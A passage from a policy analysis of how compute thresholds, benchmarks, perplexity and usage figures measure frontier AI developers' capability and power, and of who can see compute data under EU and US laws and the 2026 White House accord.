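Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for that purpose. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) provide forecasts that can be used to test this advice.

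| Threshold | Number of models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, and possibly 22 more | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 235 by 2030 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | Kumar and Manning |

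A fixed compute threshold can't single out the top 10 to 20 models for long. The EU's threshold covered more than 20 models by mid-2025, when Epoch AI's published list ends. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would have helped only briefly, because the median projection is that 10 models will exceed that level at the start of 2026 and 30 a year later.

A threshold that moves with the largest run does much better in Kumar and Manning's forecast, but it is sensitive to a single unusually large run. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10²⁵. Only six models with a compute estimate reach it, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023. Without Grok-3, the largest run would be Claude Opus 4's, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, and 18 models would qualify. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in frontier training runs instead,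 which should reduce this problem.

Missing data would be harder to overcome. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI infers that they belong on the list from their performance and their developers' resources. It rates its estimates for nine models as high-precision, but none of the nine is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together made 19 of the 33. Mandatory reports could therefore improve the ranking most for these three companies, which are the ones an assessor cares about most.

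Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI made eight of them, so even a perfect list of the top 20 models wouldn't be a list of the top 20 holders of frontier capability. A regulator deciding which models to examine needs all eight, but someone comparing companies could start with each company's best model.

### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals, as the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet according to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

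Compute can matter a great deal even if a developer with much less of it is only months behind, because the frontier moves so fast. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also triple what each FLOP can achieve every year, the effective compute behind the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind. That is close to the seven months observed. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and that their training runs differ as much as their total spending.

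Laboratories may often use similar algorithms because advances spread between them. According to SemiAnalysis, when a leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, others work out what it did and copy it, and distillation helps them catch up faster. As a result, it says, the gap between open and closed models repeatedly widens and narrows. If this is right, compute has more influence on who reaches a capability first than on who has it a year later.

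A lead in compute is useful evidence of a lead in capability, but the capability lead is probably only months long. Rivals may still care a great deal about those months, particularly if the new capability is in hacking or weapons research. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, so the true gap could be wider if American companies hold back their strongest systems.

Two countries whose best models are close in capability can still differ greatly in how much work they can do. If their models were equally good and equally efficient, the country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies. An assessor could seriously underestimate that advantage by looking only at benchmarks, or miss how good the other country's model was by looking only at chips.

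### Other ways to measure capability

Benchmarks measure what models can do more directly than compute does, but a single score can hide important differences. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026 and set a record in mathematics, yet it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

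Training cost is another possible measure. New York's law originally applied only to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, but the March 2026 amendments removed that test too. A company usually knows what it has spent, but the same money buys more every year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and better algorithms add to the effect. A company's total spending on compute is a better guide to its size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how good its models are.

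Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) for reviewing developers instead of single models. Its reason is that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of models, compute and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks).

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants companies to disclose how much of their own research AI does, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 26 October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require confidential quarterly reports to the federal government. Companies would report material changes within four business days. The group says the disclosures would centre on auditable metrics and show how humans oversee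 the automated research.

The government could use such reports to spot a company about to pull ahead of rivals with similar numbers of chips. But research automation has no agreed unit like the FLOP. One company might count the code its models write and another the experiments they run, so their figures couldn't be compared.

The newest suggestion is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring this with perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

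If the loss L in the scaling law is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity is eᴸ. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, because a more efficient method lowers it even when compute stays the same.

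Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, argued on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though Kaplan also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan warned that limits on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. An assessor relying on perplexity would face the same difficulty, because perplexity barely reflects the effects of reinforcement learning and inference, two of the main reasons why training compute has become a worse guide to capability.

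### From capability to power

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show who holds the most power, because it would leave out two of the three elements in Lovett's account of domination: dependency and the lack of effective constraints.

Many customers of AI companies can apparently leave. Axios reports that businesses were already moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones before July, and that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. The developer with the highest score may therefore have little hold over a company that uses AI for routine coding, though it has more over a customer whose work only the best model can do. If a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take the copy back, but whoever supplies the chips could still cut the customer off.

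The people most affected by an AI system may not be its customers. Someone claiming welfare benefits can't choose which model the agency uses to assess the claim. That model may be far below any compute threshold, but even a weak model can give an official a great deal of power over a claimant who has no right of appeal. The Center for Data Innovation points out that American state rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data apply to how people use AI systems, not how they build them.

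The number of users is closer to what an assessor needs, and the Joint Research Centre has published a companion study on using a model's reach to identify systemic risk. But a model with 100 million users who could switch tomorrow may give its developer less power than one with a single user, such as a tax authority, that would need three years to replace it. To tell these cases apart, an assessor would have to look at contracts, the cost of switching and the available alternatives. The assessor would also need legal evidence of who can restrain the developer, such as whether a court could order it to restore a service and whether it would have to obey.

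## Who would see the data, and who would control access?

Companies already hold most of the compute data an assessor would want. Developers know what they have trained, cloud providers know who rents their chips, and Nvidia knows where it ships its chips. A reporting law gives a government copies of some of these records, and confidentiality rules determine who else may read them.

| Holder | What it sees | What it could withhold | Who can compel it |
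|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models and training runs, before anyone else | Unreleased models, failed runs, the split between training and inference | Regulators, within the limits of each law, and courts |
| Cloud provider | Its customers and the chip-hours they use | Customers' names and how much they rent | Governments and courts where it operates |
| Chip maker | Orders, deliveries and some locations | Buyers' names and quantities | Export-control agencies and securities regulators |
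| National agency | Whatever the law makes companies file | Almost all of it, from the public | Legislatures and courts |
| Licensed auditor | Any company records it reasonably needs | Whatever the company classes as secret | The agency that licenses it |
| International body | What states agree to supply | Nearly everything except summaries | Its member states |
| The public | Published summaries, company filings, satellite images | Nothing of importance | Nobody |

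Some of these data holders compete with the companies they can observe. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic and trains rival models. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, rents the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so it knows exactly how many chips its competitor has there. Contracts limit what a provider may do with this information. American law doesn't give any regulator access to the same information.

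Nvidia sees more of the market than any one cloud provider because it sells to nearly all of them. Its Fleet Intelligence software will also show it where many chips abroad are located. When chips are scarce, Nvidia also decides who gets them first, and it has invested in some of its customers. It knows much less about who ends up using the chips, and its order book doesn't cover the chips that Google and Huawei design.

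Investors see only part of that order book. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the total, but the company need not name the customer. That is one reason Epoch AI has to estimate who bought Nvidia's chips.

### What the EU keeps confidential

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as national security and the conduct of investigations. The rule covers the technical documentation that providers hand over, including training compute figures.

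Article 78 also limits the authorities to requesting data that are strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. This protects companies from intrusive requests, but it could hinder someone assessing companies' power, who might need several years of figures to see whether one company was pulling ahead of the others.

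The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, so the AI Office could compare figures with an American agency without making either set public. Companies that build products on someone else's model receive separate documents, and the Act's list of what these must contain doesn't include training compute.

The Act does require one public record, a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 52(6), the European Commission must publish this list and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. The list need not include compute figures, but outsiders could see from it which models were in the Act's top category. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, 16 months after providers' duties began. A complete list could reveal a model before its launch, since companies must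 notify the Commission of unfinished training runs. The exception for trade secrets would probably let the Commission leave such models out, so that risk doesn't explain why it appears to have published no list at all.

In September, the Commission also declined to say which versions of models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It did not publish the full list of companies that received its August requests for information, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

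A journalist could ask for the Commission's files under a 2001 EU regulation on public access to documents. But the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The journalist could challenge a refusal in the EU's General Court. A single company's compute figure would probably be hard to obtain this way, because the exception for commercial interests protects that kind of information.

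The AI Office has also had incomplete information. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an official, larger developers were hesitant to share information, even the training data summary that the Act requires. The office could not yet compel them to do so. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

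Some campaigners want the office to check what it receives. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

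In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) supports access but argues that it isn't enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. Compute is easier to compare than safety, since the Commission has published rules for counting it, but an official inside a laboratory would still need to know what assumptions the company had made in its count.

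### American secrecy rules

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, larger developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and reports from employees. State officials may pass the incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the details of incidents. The summaries of internal-use risks would most interest someone assessing who holds power, but the law does not expressly let officials pass them on.

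Federal export files have even tighter protection. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS must keep licence applications and related information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congress has a stronger right to the information, which the chair or ranking minority member of a relevant committee can request. The committee can't disclose confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

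The Defense Production Act, on which President Biden based his reporting order, had a similar rule. If a company asked for confidential treatment, officials could not disclose its information unless the president found that secrecy was against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully broke the rule risked a year in prison. Under the order, the Commerce Department would therefore have learned about the country's largest clusters, but the public would probably have learned nothing.

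#### Auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors more access than American officials have now. Each large developer would need a yearly audit by an independent third party, which would have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. To protect its secrets, the developer could require the auditors to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

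The U.S. House of Representatives bill text of July 2026 is unclear about whether the government would receive full audit reports or only redacted ones. One clause gives the Attorney General and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security access to the redacted audit report. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. If the bill advances, Congress would need to settle which clause applies to audits.

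The rules for the largest developers are clearer. The licensed body that assesses them would have to report to the Under Secretary at least every six months and disclose any material limits on what it had been able to see. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad. The public would get only the redacted version, because the bill exempts reports and supporting material given to the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act.

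None of the required filings includes a compute total, so the government would receive one only if an auditor found it relevant to catastrophic risk. If a company had excellent safety controls, its auditor would have no particular reason to mention that it also had ten times its nearest rival's computing power.

The bill gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. CAISI relies instead on agreements with companies, and the government signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI said its work would include evaluating models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These tests could show the government how capable a model is,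 but not how many copies its developer could run.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

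The accord itself gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

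The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments on the White House's list involves reporting compute. An auditor might come across compute records while checking a company's controls, but according to Mascellino, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Government officials and the public might therefore never learn what the auditors found.

Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, although Desai has a commercial interest in the answer as the head of a company that sells AI assurance. The accord relies on voluntary commitments, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require assessors of the largest developers to be licensed and would penalise companies that denied them access.

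Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest American cloud providers, are not among the six signatories. Even if the signatories extended the accord to compute, it would miss many of the records that link chips to the developers using them.

### Why keep compute data secret?

Companies have good commercial reasons to object to publication. Rivals would gain clues about a laboratory's next model, and a supplier who knew the laboratory was short of chips could charge it more. If spies got into a government's file, they could steal every company's data at once.

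Site records also create physical risks. A saboteur could use a list of data centres and their tenants to identify the most important buildings, and a thief could use it to work out where to look for a particular company's model weights.

These reasons don't apply equally to all compute data. Outsiders have already found the largest American sites, so keeping their locations secret would achieve little, although the tenants' names may still be worth protecting. And because training compute grows so quickly, a figure from two years ago reveals much less about a company's plans than one from last month.

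### Why let more people see it?

Legislatures, courts, rivals and citizens can't contest claims about compute if they can't see the evidence. Suppose a ministry tells parliament that a foreign rival has pulled ahead and that the country's largest AI company therefore needs public money and an exemption from competition law. If only the ministry and the company have the figures, members of parliament can't check the claim before they vote. Officials could also release only the figures that support their case.

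Openness also helps correct mistakes. Satellite images contradicted Elon Musk's announcement that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. If both the claim and the evidence had been in a confidential file, the error might have lasted much longer.

An American judge can order a company to hand over confidential records in a lawsuit and restrict who reads them, in some cases to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. A rival with an antitrust claim could use this process to check a company's account of its computing power. A citizen who merely worries that the company is too powerful has no grounds to sue and may have only the published data.

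### Could the watcher become too powerful?

An agency can't interfere in OpenAI's choices just by knowing how many chips the company uses, so collecting data about a company isn't domination in Pettit's sense. The data becomes dangerous when the agency also has the power to act on it.

If BIS had detailed figures on everyone's compute, it would know which company a delayed export licence would hurt most. The 2018 export-control law exempts BIS's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company that suspected favouritism would have limited recourse in court. Lovett's three elements would all be present to some degree: the company depends on the licence, BIS has more power than the company, and the external constraints on BIS are weak. Congress is one such constraint, but it usually acts slowly.

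The FRONTIER Act would place more safeguards on a similarly strong power. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days and show the developer the information behind it at a hearing. Federal courts could review final orders, but they could intervene against a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A republican might still worry about those 45 days, though the power is much less arbitrary than one with no time limit or hearing.

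These safeguards protect the companies, but assessors also have to consider the people whom powerful companies might dominate. Someone has to be able to restrain a developer, and an agency would need both information and legal powers to do it. The republican solution is to give the agency both and make it accountable to people it doesn't control.

Private holders need similar scrutiny. An enforceable contract limits SpaceX's power over Anthropic at Colossus 1, but Anthropic would still be vulnerable if the contract allowed SpaceX to end the arrangement at short notice.

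A government that collects compute data may itself need to be assessed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies, according to Stan. The task force therefore answers to a president whose intelligence agencies and armed forces may be among the most important users of frontier AI. The accord doesn't require the government to disclose its own use of compute, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security systems. An assessor who relied on official data could learn a lot about the companies but almost nothing about the government.

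*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme version of this danger, that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. One of the main risk factors it identifies is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government have much more capable AI than anyone else. It recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities, the rules they train their models to follow, and how they are using their compute. It also recommends that several independent parties have access to the capabilities themselves.

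Most reporting laws require less than a full account of how a company is using its compute. A training total is fixed once training ends, but the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe could come from how the company uses its chips afterwards.

If openness is voluntary, the people planning to abuse their access might also decide what to share. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to require these measures through regulation, legislation and the terms on which they buy AI. They recommend building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, so that the executive isn't the only branch able to understand what developers report. They also advise against merging frontier development into a single centralised project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

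### Remedies for one-sided access

The least intrusive remedy is to publish only totals. The EU publishes combined data centre energy figures for each country and for the whole Union, but keeps those for individual sites confidential. Totals work less well when they cover few companies. If a government published the combined compute of the two largest developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

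A measure of concentration would reveal less about any one company. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 give an index of about 2,200. Five equal companies would score 2,000 and a single company 10,000, so compute was spread fairly evenly among those five. The index would be the same if OpenAI and SpaceXAI swapped their shares of compute, so citizens would learn how concentrated computing power was but not who had it.

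Giving the data to several independent holders makes it harder for any one of them to hide or misuse a figure. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by letting state attorneys general receive some reports. Most attorneys general are elected separately from the president, so they are a better check on the Commerce Department than another federal agency would be. But each additional copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the data.

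An audit trail records who has looked at the data. EU law requires police forces to log who consults or discloses personal data in their automated systems, and when and why they do so. Article 78 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't explicitly require a comparable log for companies' compute figures. Logs can deter an official from passing one company's figures to a favoured rival if someone outside the official's chain of command reads them. They don't give access to outsiders who need the figures.

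Under international custody, no single government would control the data, but such an arrangement can be secretive. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, for example, bars the agency from passing on what it learns about a state, except to its governing board and to staff who need the information. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material it safeguards only if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Such a body can reassure rival governments, but citizens would depend on what their governments allowed it to publish. The open letter that Uuk summarises supports an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, but Uuk's description of the plan does not include compute records.

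Giving legislators access would require the fewest new arrangements, at least in the United States. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions let agencies withhold information from the public, but the Act gives them no authority to withhold it from Congress. The export-control law also lets ranking members request information, so the president's party can't block a request just by controlling a committee. That protection will matter less from January, when Democrats take over both chambers and their committee chairs will be able to ask a Republican administration for BIS's files. But BIS can give them only what it has, and it has no general register of the large clusters inside the United States. To find out who controls those, a committee would have to ask the companies and subpoena any that refused.
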